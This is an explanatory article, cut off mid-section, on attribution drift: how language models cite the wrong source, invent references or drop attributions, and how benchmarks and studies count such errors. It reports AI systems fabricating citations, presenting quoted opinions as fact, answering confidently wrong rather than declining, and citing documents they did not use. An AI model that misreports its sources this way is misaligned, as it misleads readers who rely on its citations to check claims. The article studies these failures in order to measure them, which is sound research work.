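# Attribution drift: how language models assign claims to the wrong source over long outputs

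## How models cite sources and the ways a citation can be wrong

A language model writes text by predicting it one small unit at a time. Many products built on language models, including chatbots, search assistants and research tools, now add citations so that readers can check a statement against its source. These citations are often wrong. A model may attach a true statement to a document that does not contain it, or cite a document that does not exist. Attribution drift is a rise in the rate of these errors as the output or conversation gets longer or the number of sources grows.

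A *claim* is one checkable statement in a model's output. An *attribution* presents a document or person as the source of a claim. A *citation marker* shows the attribution in the text, usually as a bracketed number or a web link.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a user gives a model three documents and asks how well a new blood-pressure drug works.

- Source 1 is a trial of 400 adults in which the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points on average.
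- Source 2 is a trial of 60 adults with an average fall of 12 points.
- Source 3 is a news article. It quotes a critic who calls the effect "too small to justify the price", and it reports the result of source 1 at second hand.

A correct answer would be: "In a trial of 400 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source 1). In a trial of 60 adults, it lowered blood pressure by 12 points (source 2). One critic considers the effect too small to justify the price (source 3)." Each source contains the claim attributed to it.

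### How a claim gets its citation

A model can draw on two stores of information. The *context window* is the text available to the model while it writes, including retrieved documents and its own earlier output. *Parametric memory* is the information it retained from training. All three invented sources are in the context window. If the drug were real and famous, the model could also produce a figure from parametric memory, and the reader could not tell from the sentence alone which store the figure came from.

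Users seldom have exactly the right documents to hand. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means fetching documents and placing them in the context window before the model answers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, describe a small system of this kind, which they built to answer questions about scientific papers. It splits the papers into sentences and turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, and then scores every sentence *s* against the question *q* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

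similarity(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The system extracts key phrases from the 12 highest-scoring sentences, adds them to the question and searches again, because a scientist may ask about "noise" when the paper uses the term "acoustic emissions". It stops searching once it has 60 sentences. Each sentence goes into the prompt with its paper's title, its section heading and an ID number. A language model then writes the answer, with instructions to use only these sentences and to name the paper and section behind each claim.

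Some tools load every document into the model's context window instead of searching for relevant ones. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, did this with a newsroom collection of 300 documents and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The collection took up about 923,000 of the million tokens available (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A *deep research agent* instead searches the web over many steps and writes a long cited report. In some of these systems, several agents pass text to one another, which creates more chances to lose a source.

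Standard RAG gives the model documents, but a designer still has to add a mechanism for citing them, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. Most of the work they reviewed relies on prompting the model to cite.

A citation marker produced this way is predicted like any other text. Suppose the model has just written "the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source". It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The token "1" will probably get most of the probability, but "2", "3" and "4" will get some too. No step in this procedure checks whether source 1 contains the number 8, so the marker can be wrong. *GhostCite* (2026) describes the same mechanism for full bibliographic references, which follow a rigid template that a model can reproduce even when the paper doesn't exist.

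Of the approaches in the survey that draw on outside documents, 18% write the answer first and look for evidence afterwards. A citation added this way may well support its claim, but the system didn't use the source when it wrote the claim. For this reason, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) separate a citation's correctness from its faithfulness.

### What "drift" and "support" mean

The research has no settled definition of "attribution drift". Schreieder and colleagues found that terminology is inconsistent across the field, with 75% of the papers using the term citing, 62% attributing and 13% quoting, and many using more than one. Hagar and colleagues use "attribution drift" to describe a model turning somebody's opinion into a plain statement, which can happen within a single sentence. In *Citation Drift*, Seetha Ram (2025) uses the related term "citation drift" for references that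 change, disappear or become fabrications over a conversation.

The definition given at the start, a rise in the *rate* of attribution errors, covers a wider range of errors than Hagar's but requires stronger evidence. If a model gets 5% of its attributions wrong, a text with 20 claims will contain about one error and a text with 200 claims about ten. This is not drift, because the rate is the same. Drift would be, say, an error rate of 5% in the first 20 claims and 15% in the last 20. Neither a single wrong citation, however bad, nor an error count from texts of one length is evidence of drift.

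Counting errors also requires a test for when a citation is right. A source *supports* a claim if a reader of the source alone could conclude that the claim is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea as Attributable to Identified Sources in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence *s*, read at a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary listener, at a chosen level of confidence, would affirm "According to *P*, *s*." The time matters because a sentence such as "the newest trial is small" changes its meaning from year to year. A sentence that depends on context, such as "It was larger in the other trial," has to be rewritten to name the drug and the trials before anyone can test it.

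The test does not check whether *s* is true or assess the quality of the source *P*, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to separate measures.

### Seven kinds of error

Each sentence in the table is one a model could write from the three invented sources.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented source | "A review of nine trials found an average fall of 10 points (source 4)." | There is no source 4 and no such review. |
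| Misassignment | "In a trial of 400 adults the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source 2)." | Source 1 makes this claim; source 2 does not. |
| Claim merged from two sources | "In a trial of 400 adults the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points (source 1)." | The number of adults comes from source 1 and the result from source 2. |
| Overstated support | "The drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points in everyone who takes it (source 1)." | Source 1 gives an average for 400 adults. |
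| Missing citation | "In a smaller trial the fall was 12 points." | The claim is right but has no marker. |
| Second-hand citation | "In a trial of 400 adults the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source 3)." | Source 3 only repeats what source 1 reports. |
| Lost attribution | "The effect is too small to justify the price (source 3)." | This is a critic's opinion, and the critic has vanished. |

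The misassigned, uncited and second-hand sentences in the table are all true, so a fact-checker who asks only whether a statement is correct will pass them. Sourcing therefore needs its own score, and evaluators who have scored it have found poor results. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

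A fabricated reference may be only partly false. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a hand count of 100 fabricated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were completely made up and 27 had corrupted details, such as a wrong author or title. The paper also found that models fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, even when given real search results.

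*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes "citation failure", where a helpful answer does not cite complete evidence, from "response failure", where the answer is flawed and no complete evidence for it could exist. The same distinction separates misassignment from merging. Changing "source 2" to "source 1" corrects the misassigned sentence in the table, but changing the citation can't correct the merged sentence, because no trial of 400 adults with a 12-point fall exists.

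Overstatement comes in degrees, which makes it harder to pin down. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) sets out a condition for it:

claim_force(c) ≤ evidence_force(e)

Here *c* is the claim, *e* is the cited passage, and "force" covers the relation asserted, the certainty, the scope, the period for which the claim holds, and the numerical precision. A claim fails if it exceeds its passage on any of these. The phrase "in everyone who takes it" fails on scope. If source 1 had reported only that patients on the drug tended to have lower blood pressure, "the drug lowers blood pressure" would fail on relation. If it had said that the drug "may lower" blood pressure, the same claim would fail on certainty.

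People also overstate their sources, so the human standard for a model's citations is itself imperfect. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort citation errors into nine categories and found published examples for eight; the ninth is a residual class. In one example, a paper only counted how many focus groups other studies had held, but later authors cited it as *recommending* a number. The paper's authors checked 205 articles that cited them and found this kind of misreading in 50.7%. Liu and colleagues also quote a 2015 review of medical journals that estimated that 25.4% of quotations from other work contained some error.

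Human judges also sometimes disagree about which kind of error a citation contains. Two researchers on the project relabelled 49 of each other's examples without seeing the original labels, and their agreement was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is respectable, but it means the categories are hard to separate cleanly, so counts by category deserve more caution than counts of right and wrong.

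### Source confusion and reference confusion

Martin-Boyle and colleagues independently found the boundary between misassignment and merging when they classified errors in a model's answers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine papers they had written on aeroacoustics and the non-destructive testing of materials. They put the questions to the RAG system described above and commented on every answer. A team of three scientists, a model developer and a specialist in human-computer interaction then sorted the comments into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

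Ten more scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, tested the scheme. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions, 120 in all. In two-hour sessions, they read the answers and talked through their reactions, first without guidance and then with a checklist of 34 questions drawn from the scheme.

Two of the error patterns sound alike. *Reference confusion* is citing the wrong work for a specific piece of content. When asked about modelling approaches across three papers, the system repeatedly matched the papers' years with the wrong contents, and one expert remarked that it was "struggling to correctly keep track of which citation is which." *Source confusion* is mixing material across papers, such as by attributing a technique from one paper to the experiments of another. In one answer about four papers, the system described a central theme "in all three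 papers", but the content it then gave appeared only in the fourth.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues classify reference confusion as an incorrect answer and source confusion as a failure of synthesis. In the invented example, the 8-point result with a marker for source 2 is reference confusion, and the 400-person trial with a 12-point fall is source confusion. The match is not exact, because source confusion also covers a correct finding credited to the wrong paper in the running text, without any marker. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also describe a related error, *document linking failure*, in which the answer treats all the papers as a group and the reader cannot tell which paper supports which statement.

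| Error | Experts who noticed it unprompted (of 10) | Experts who noticed it with the checklist (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference confusion | 4 | 0 |
| Source confusion | 3 | 2 |
| Document linking failure | 2 | 1 |
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |

The last row is striking because these readers had written the papers in question, yet hardly any of them looked at the citation details until a checklist prompted them to. One noticed an error because it was in their own name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know models fabricate references, and that checking bibliographic details in a timed session is burdensome. An expert's approval of an answer is little evidence that its citations are correct unless the expert checked them.

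The figures count people who noticed an error, so they are not an error rate. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that the team chose because it could run on local machines. It is far weaker than the models in today's commercial products, so how often it erred can't be applied to current models, but the distinction between the two confusions does not depend on the model.

### When an opinion becomes a fact

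The newsroom study by Hagar and colleagues mainly concerns lost attribution. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In the summer of 2025, they asked three tools five questions, ranging from very broad (the main arguments for a ban) to very specific (the arguments in one court case, with page numbers). ChatGPT and NotebookLM, a Google product that shows citations, retrieved passages from the documents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro processed them in full. Gemini and NotebookLM answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, giving 15 answers each. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers, for a total of 40.

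One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of the 40, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. (The paper's results section swaps the number of answers for ChatGPT and Gemini, but this doesn't change the rates, because four of ten and six of fifteen are both 40%.) Errors were clustered, averaging four per faulty answer for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

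Few of these errors were invented names or numbers. In one common pattern, the tool described a document in ways its text didn't support, such as saying an article was for a general audience. In the other, the tool dropped attributions. It presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and it asserted as its own the concerns that a news article had quoted from a source. Sometimes it hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held the view. Both patterns occurred with retrieval and with whole documents in the context window, so retrieval alone does not prevent them.

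A citation can point to the right source and still lose the attribution. Suppose a model writes, "The effect is too small to justify the price (source 3)." Those words appear in source 3, but as a critic's opinion, and a reader who wants to weigh the opinion needs to know whose it is. The "According to P, s" test catches this error if the judge applies it strictly, because source 3 only supports the claim that a critic considers the effect too small.

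The study's measurements are limited. It covers one topic, with one annotator and 40 answers from tools that newer versions have since replaced. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional. NotebookLM's lead is based on only fifteen answers, two of them faulty. Hagar and colleagues report no separate count for lost attribution, so the study shows that the error occurs in ordinary use but not how often.

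### A claim that needs two sources and cites one

For example, the sentence "The smaller trial produced the larger fall (source 2)" is true, but it follows from sources 1 and 2 together. A reader who has only source 2 cannot confirm it, because source 2 contains nothing about the other trial.

The formal definition covers this case, since *P* may be a set of passages and Rashkin and colleagues allow reasoning across the set. Their example adds the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sentence about the smaller trial is fully supported only when *P* includes both trials, so citing source 2 alone leaves out a necessary citation. This is not a misassignment, because source 2 supplies half of the evidence, or a merged claim, because the sentence keeps the two trials apart. The error lowers citation recall, the share of claims needing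 a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. The system's format may be the cause. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 64% of the studies allowed several citations for one claim, and a format that allows only one cannot cite this sentence properly.

Attribution is harder to judge when a model calculates a figure from its sources. Suppose it writes, "Across the two trials the drug lowered blood pressure by 8.5 points (sources 1 and 2)." Weighting each trial by its size gives (400 × 8 + 60 × 12) / 460, or about 8.5, but a reader who averages the two results equally gets 10. Both sources exist and both trial results are correct, yet whether they support the claim depends on a method that neither source contains. Rashkin and colleagues list numerical reasoning and background knowledge among the difficulties in applying their test, and they let whoever runs it decide how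 much confidence to require. The model should state its method in the sentence so that a reader can redo the calculation.

### A citation to an article that repeats the finding

The second-hand sentence in the table cites the news article (source 3) for the 8-point result. This citation meets the definition of support, because someone who read only the article could conclude that the claim is true. It also isn't an ordinary misassignment, because the article does contain the claim. A checker that tests only for support will mark the citation correct.

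There are still good reasons to treat a secondhand citation as an error when the original is available. If the journalist misread the trial, the model repeats the mistake, and readers can't see it from the citation. Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that citing famous works instead of original sources also credits ideas to the wrong person and most harms researchers who already receive too little recognition. The habit is older than language models; *GhostCite* refers to an estimate that scholars copy a substantial fraction of their citations from secondary sources without consulting the original. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (2025) reports that some AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, and a BBC/EBU toolkit for assessing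 news answers lists wrong attribution of such content as a separate error type. If the original is unavailable, a model can cite honestly by naming the secondary source, as in "A news article reports a trial in which the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source 3)."

Repetition does more damage when a model counts it as confirmation. "Two sources put the fall at 8 points (sources 1 and 3)" sounds stronger than a citation to source 1 alone, but there was only one trial. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested twelve models for this mistake in *LaunderBench*. They wrote 100 scenarios about fictional subjects so that the models could not rely on knowledge from training. In each, a model saw five pages that agreed on a fact but all traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven of the models presented the fact as established in 29–96% of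 the scenarios. The other five did so in 0–5%, but accepted 79–100% of matched cases that rested on independent records, so caution alone does not explain their low rates.

In a stricter version of the experiment, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral tone and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5 called the fact established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages shared one origin and in 93 of 100 when they had two independent origins. For o3 the figures were 12 and 71, and for Claude Opus 4.8 they were 0 and 50. No other model made a comparable distinction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had scored almost perfectly before, accepted the fact in most shared-origin cases, so their earlier scores had depended on the weakness stated in the original source.

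Jiao and colleagues call the failure "citation laundering", but *Relevant Is Not Warranted* uses the same phrase for overstated support, so the term needs to be defined whenever it is used. Their scenarios are synthetic and can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is on the open web. The researchers also showed the models every link between the pages, whereas a deployed system has to reconstruct those links from quotations, dates and similar wording, any of which can be missing or misleading.

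## How attribution errors are counted

To calculate an error rate, researchers split a model's text into claims, decide which claims need a citation, match each claim to its citations, fetch the cited sources, and judge whether those sources support the claim. The choices made at each step can change the result by many percentage points, which is one reason published figures differ so widely.

### From a text to a list of checks

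The simplest unit to check is the sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses it in ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for scoring a model's citations automatically. But a sentence can contain several claims. Suppose a model writes, "In a 12-week trial of 400 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source 1)," and source 1 doesn't give the trial's length. Counting by sentence gives one failure out of one, while counting the number of adults, the duration and the result as separate claims gives one failure out of three.

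Some sentences, such as "I'm happy to help," need no citation. Gao and colleagues found so few of these that they counted every sentence. Other evaluators count only statements that have a citation, which leaves uncited claims out of the score.

Matching claims to citation markers can be difficult because a marker at the end of a paragraph may cover only the last sentence or the whole paragraph. Products also format citations differently. For *DeepResearch Bench*, a test of deep research agents, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) converted the citations of several search models into bracketed numbers at the ends of sentences before scoring them. If such a conversion puts a number after the wrong sentence, a correct citation will look like a misassignment.

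Fetching the source was easy in ALCE. The models cited 100-word passages from fixed collections, one of which was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so no source could change or disappear. On the live web, a page may have changed since the model read it, or it may block automated downloads. A whole web page will also support more claims than any 100-word passage taken from it, but the reader has more text to search.

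The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim. A person can do this, but Du and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one long report, so large tests rely on models. An *entailment model* is trained specifically to decide whether one text implies another. ALCE uses one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the claim and written instructions for making the judgment.

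### Recall and precision

ALCE has two citation scores. *Citation recall* falls when a sentence lacks adequate sources, and *citation precision* falls when a sentence cites sources that don't help support it.

Let φ(P, s) equal 1 if the judge finds that the passages P, read together, support the sentence s, and 0 if not. Let C be the passages that the text cites for s. Then:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

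A text's recall is the average of its sentences' scores. The judge reads the cited passages together, so a sentence that draws on two sources can pass if it cites both.

For precision, each marker gets its own score. A marker pointing to passage c is *irrelevant* if c does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without c:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A marker scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the marker is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A text's precision is the average score of its markers. A redundant marker does not lower precision as long as its source supports the sentence on its own. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

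Now suppose a model writes a short report on the blood-pressure drug, with ten sentences that need a citation and twelve markers.

| Sentences in the invented report | Sentences | Markers | Markers that help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully supported, one marker each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully supported, two markers each | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| One marker each, but the source does not support the sentence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
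| No marker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 |

Recall is 6/10, or 60%. Precision is 9/12, or 75%.

All nine helpful markers are on the six supported sentences, because ALCE gives no credit to markers on other sentences. This is harsh when a sentence needs two sources and cites only one. In "The smaller trial produced the larger fall (source 2)," the marker points to half of the evidence but scores 0, the same as a marker pointing to an irrelevant source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision score overlooks partial support.

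The definition of precision can change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same outputs from seven models under ALCE's definitions and a second set. GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition, the lowest of the seven, and 72.3% under the second, higher than three of the other models. Its recall changed little, from 23.7% to 26.1%.

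High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. A system can copy the best-matching passage word for word, cite it, and get almost perfect recall and precision, so ALCE also measures fluency and whether the answer is correct.

The scores also depend heavily on the questions. On factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the version of ChatGPT that Gao and colleagues tested in 2023 had a recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. On open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, with web pages as sources, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. These models are long obsolete, but the gap is a reason not to compare rates across different tasks.

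### Separating misassignment from invention

In the invented report, three sentences cite sources that don't support them. All three might be misassigned claims, such as "In a trial of 400 adults the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source 2)," where source 1 makes the claim. Or the model might have made up all three claims, as in "The drug halved the number of strokes (source 2)," where no source mentions strokes. Recall is 60% and precision is 75% in both cases, but changing the markers would fix only the misassigned claims.

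The evaluator can tell these cases apart by keeping a copy of every document the model had available and, for each sentence that fails the support check, repeating the check on the documents that the sentence didn't cite.

- If one of them supports the sentence alone, the error is a misassignment.
- If one of them supports the sentence only in combination with the cited source, the sentence needs another citation.
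- If no document or combination of documents supports it, the model added the claim itself. The claim may still be true, since the model could have produced it from parametric memory.

If the search shows that source 1 supports two of the three sentences and no source supports the third, the misassignment rate is 2 in 10 and the invention rate is 1 in 10. The remaining failure is the sentence with no marker, and the same search can show whether a source for it was available.

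*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in deep research systems, reports a case in which an agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC US had announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI, and that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited source did not contain the 0.5% figure. The figure appeared in a LinkedIn post and an article by PwC, both of which the agent had been given but did not cite. ALCE's recall for the agent's sentence would be 0, the same as if the agent had invented the figure.

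Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *CiteEval*, arguing that support from the cited source is a poor proxy for citation quality. They judge each citation against everything the system retrieved, the user's question and the rest of the answer. With this context, a judge can detect that a model cited a news article when the original trial was available.

Outsiders often can't run this search on commercial research agents, which don't reveal everything they retrieved. The search can also produce false matches, because the judge compares each claim with many documents. If the judge wrongly accepts 1 in 100 unrelated documents and its mistakes are independent, a search through 50 such documents has about a 40% chance of producing at least one false match (1 − 0.99^50). An invented claim will then look like a misassignment, so someone should read the matched passages before counting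 them. Even a correct match doesn't prove that the model took the claim from that document.

### How reliable the judges are

Early automatic judges were usually right, but not reliable enough to measure small differences. ALCE's entailment model was 85.1% accurate on recall and 77.6% on precision when compared with human labels. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 reached about 85% accuracy when judging citations from New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, and the paper warns that this overlap may have biased the result. *AttributionBench* (2024), a benchmark for automatic judges, tested several open models, GPT-4, and a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task. It concluded that automatic attribution checking was still "very challenging".

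Newer judges seem to do better. Du and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts with people's on 100 randomly chosen pairs of statements and web pages. The model agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. The sample is small, and the 92% is based only on the pairs that people rejected. Xu and colleagues report that their automatic scores correlate strongly with human judgments, but correlation is a weaker requirement than agreement, because a judge that scored every system 20 points lower than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

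*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity that covers citations along with other qualities of a report, used three LLM judges to score the same systems. The top four systems came out in the same order each time, but the winner's overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Judge errors affect the measurement of drift in a predictable way, as long as they stay constant. Take a judge that accepts 96% of good citations and wrongly accepts 8% of bad ones, in line with the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a share p of the citations is good, the judge will accept a share of

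0.96p + 0.08(1 − p)

If the true error rate is 5%, the measured rate will be 8.4%, and if the true rate is 15%, the measured rate will be 17.2%. A rise of 10 points is measured as 8.8 points, so the judge makes the drift look slightly smaller than it is. The distortion is more serious if the judge's accuracy changes with length. For example, if it misses evidence more often in long web pages, and later parts of a report cite longer pages, the measured error rate will rise even though the model's citations are no worse. This wouldn't be visible in an average agreement figure, so a study of drift also needs human checks at both ends of the length range.

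### Why one benchmark reports 94% and another 65%

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* presents two benchmark results side by side. On DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On *DRACO*, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the lower score on *DRACO* doesn't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026.

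| | DeepResearch Bench | *DRACO* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 100 written by experts, half in English and half in Chinese | 100 adapted from difficult English requests to Perplexity |
| What the score counts | Statements with a link whose page supports them | Expert criteria about citing primary source documents |
| Sources the evaluator fetches | The text of each cited web page | None |
| Dead links | No stated rule | The judge cannot detect them |
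| Claims without a citation | Ignored, but a report with no citations at all scores 0 | No effect unless a criterion covers them |

For DeepResearch Bench, an LLM judge extracts every statement that has a link and merges statements that give the same fact from the same page. A program then downloads the text of each page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. The accuracy for one task is the number of supported statement-page pairs divided by the total number of pairs, and the final score is the average over the 100 tasks. This score is a form of precision, so it does not measure how many claims lacked a citation.

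Averaging by task also affects the score. If a system gets 2 of 2 citations right in one report and 50 of 100 right in another, its score is 75%, although only 51% of all its citations are right.

The range of 78% to 94% leaves out the weakest systems, including one of Perplexity's search models, which had the lowest accuracy at 39%. The four dedicated research agents scored 78% (OpenAI), 81% (Gemini), 84% (Grok) and 90% (Perplexity). Two Claude models with a search tool scored 94%. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about 10 supported citations per task, while Gemini's agent averaged 111. Given their accuracy, that implies roughly 25 unsupported citations in each Gemini report and fewer than one in each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

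Scores change a lot when uncited claims count against the system. *DREAM* (2026) evaluates three open-source research agents. Two of them scored only 4.8 and 1.0 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cited anything, rather than because they linked to the wrong pages. The agent that scored 4.8 had the highest factuality score of the three, at 58.

*DRACO* works from a list of criteria that experts wrote for each task, 39 on average, of which about 5 concern citations. The judge sees the user's request, the report and one criterion at a time, and answers "met" or "unmet". Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is:

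score = points earned / total of all positive points

with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

The two methods can score the same blood-pressure report very differently. Suppose the experts award 10 points each for citing the original reports of the 400-person and 60-person trials. A model cites both but swaps them, so each result links to the wrong trial. Under *DRACO*'s method, it earns 20 points out of 20, because the judge checks that both citations are present but doesn't open either page. Under DeepResearch Bench's method, its accuracy is 0 out of 2. Now suppose another model cites only the news article, for the 8-point result. The article supports the claim, so DeepResearch Bench's method gives 100%, while *DRACO*'s gives 0%.

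The 65% score therefore can't mean that 35% of the citations were wrong. The score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. The best system, Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, earned 64.6% of the citation points but passed 75.1% of the citation criteria when each counted equally. On that unweighted measure, the same agent running on the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher, at 76.0%.

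*DRACO*'s tasks are also deliberately hard. Perplexity drew them from requests where users had shown dissatisfaction with an answer, and the experts had to revise any task on which Perplexity's agent scored above 90%. Perplexity built the benchmark and its product ranked first, which is a reason for caution, although the revision rule worked against its agent.

A dead link can change a support score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a report has 100 links, of which 75 lead to pages that support the claim, 15 lead to pages that don't, and 10 are dead. Accuracy is 75% if the evaluator counts dead links as failures and 83% if the evaluator excludes them. Du and colleagues don't state which method they used. A dead link might be a real page that has moved or an address that the model invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*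 criticizes existing research-agent benchmarks for not checking whether cited addresses exist.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) collects scores from many such benchmarks, which use different metrics and often test different model versions. Du and colleagues collected their outputs in April and May 2025, while the newest model in *DRACO*'s results is Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Neither benchmark's published results include a model from the second half of 2026, so current error rates on these tests could be considerably lower.

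### Tests of search engines and news assistants

Two large studies of consumer products reported much higher failure rates than DeepResearch Bench, using different tasks and units.

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published a test of eight AI search tools by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task should have been easy, because they chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

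The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). GovTech reports error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, with ChatGPT Search at 67% (134 errors in 200 queries). The tools rarely declined to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

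This test measures how well a tool finds the source of a given text, which is a different task from citing sources while writing an answer. Some of the publishers also block AI companies' crawlers, so a tool may not have had permission to read the article. In that case, it should have said that it couldn't identify the source. The choice of task greatly affects the results. Less than two months after the Tow Center published a 94% error rate for Grok 3, Du and colleagues collected reports from Grok's research mode and found that 84% of its citations were accurate.

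In the EBU/BBC study, the source of the earlier figure of 31% for serious sourcing problems, journalists scored whole answers that assistants gave to news questions in 14 languages. According to the full report, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any type, and sourcing was the most common cause. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. The EBU attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

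There is some evidence of improvement. The BBC published a smaller study of its own in February 2025. When the EBU and BBC compared only the BBC's results from the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. The organizers were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but the October 2025 edition appears to be the latest. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted that edition's figures of 45% and 31%.

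An error rate per answer can't be compared directly with an error rate per claim. Suppose 5% of an assistant's attributions are wrong and the errors occur at random. An answer with 8 attributions has a 34% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^8), and an answer with 20 has a 64% chance. So a figure like 31% could result from a fairly low error rate per claim, though the journalists counted only serious problems and included missing sources as well as wrong ones. Longer answers will also contain errors more often even without drift, so a test for drift has to measure errors per claim or per citation, not per answer.

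### How often people get citations wrong

A model's error rate is easier to interpret next to a human one. The best available comparison is the 25.4% error rate for quotations in a 2015 review of medical journals, which Liu and colleagues cite. "Quotation" here means any statement that an article attributes to another work, whether or not it uses the original words, so it is close to a claim with a citation marker. Liu and colleagues also cite a figure of 50.7%, but it is a poor baseline because it covers citations of a single paper.

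On DeepResearch Bench, between 10% and 22% of the dedicated agents' citations failed. That looks better than the error rate in medical articles, but the review counted minor errors, such as a slightly wrong number. The benchmark's LLM judge may let some of these pass because it only has to decide whether a page gives "sufficient evidence" for a statement. Medical articles also make narrower technical claims than many of the benchmark's reports. Still, the review's error rate is too high to support the common assumption that human authors' citations are nearly always right. A model whose citations failed 5% of the time under the review's standard would cite sources much more accurately than the average medical article.

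## The difference between a source that supports a claim and one the model used

A support check doesn't show whether the model used the cited source to write the claim. A model can produce a claim from parametric memory and then cite a document that happens to support it. That citation will pass the check, but it misleads readers about where the claim came from.

### Correct and faithful citations

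Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, define the two properties separately. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the claim. It is *faithful* if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one of those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document causally influenced the claim.

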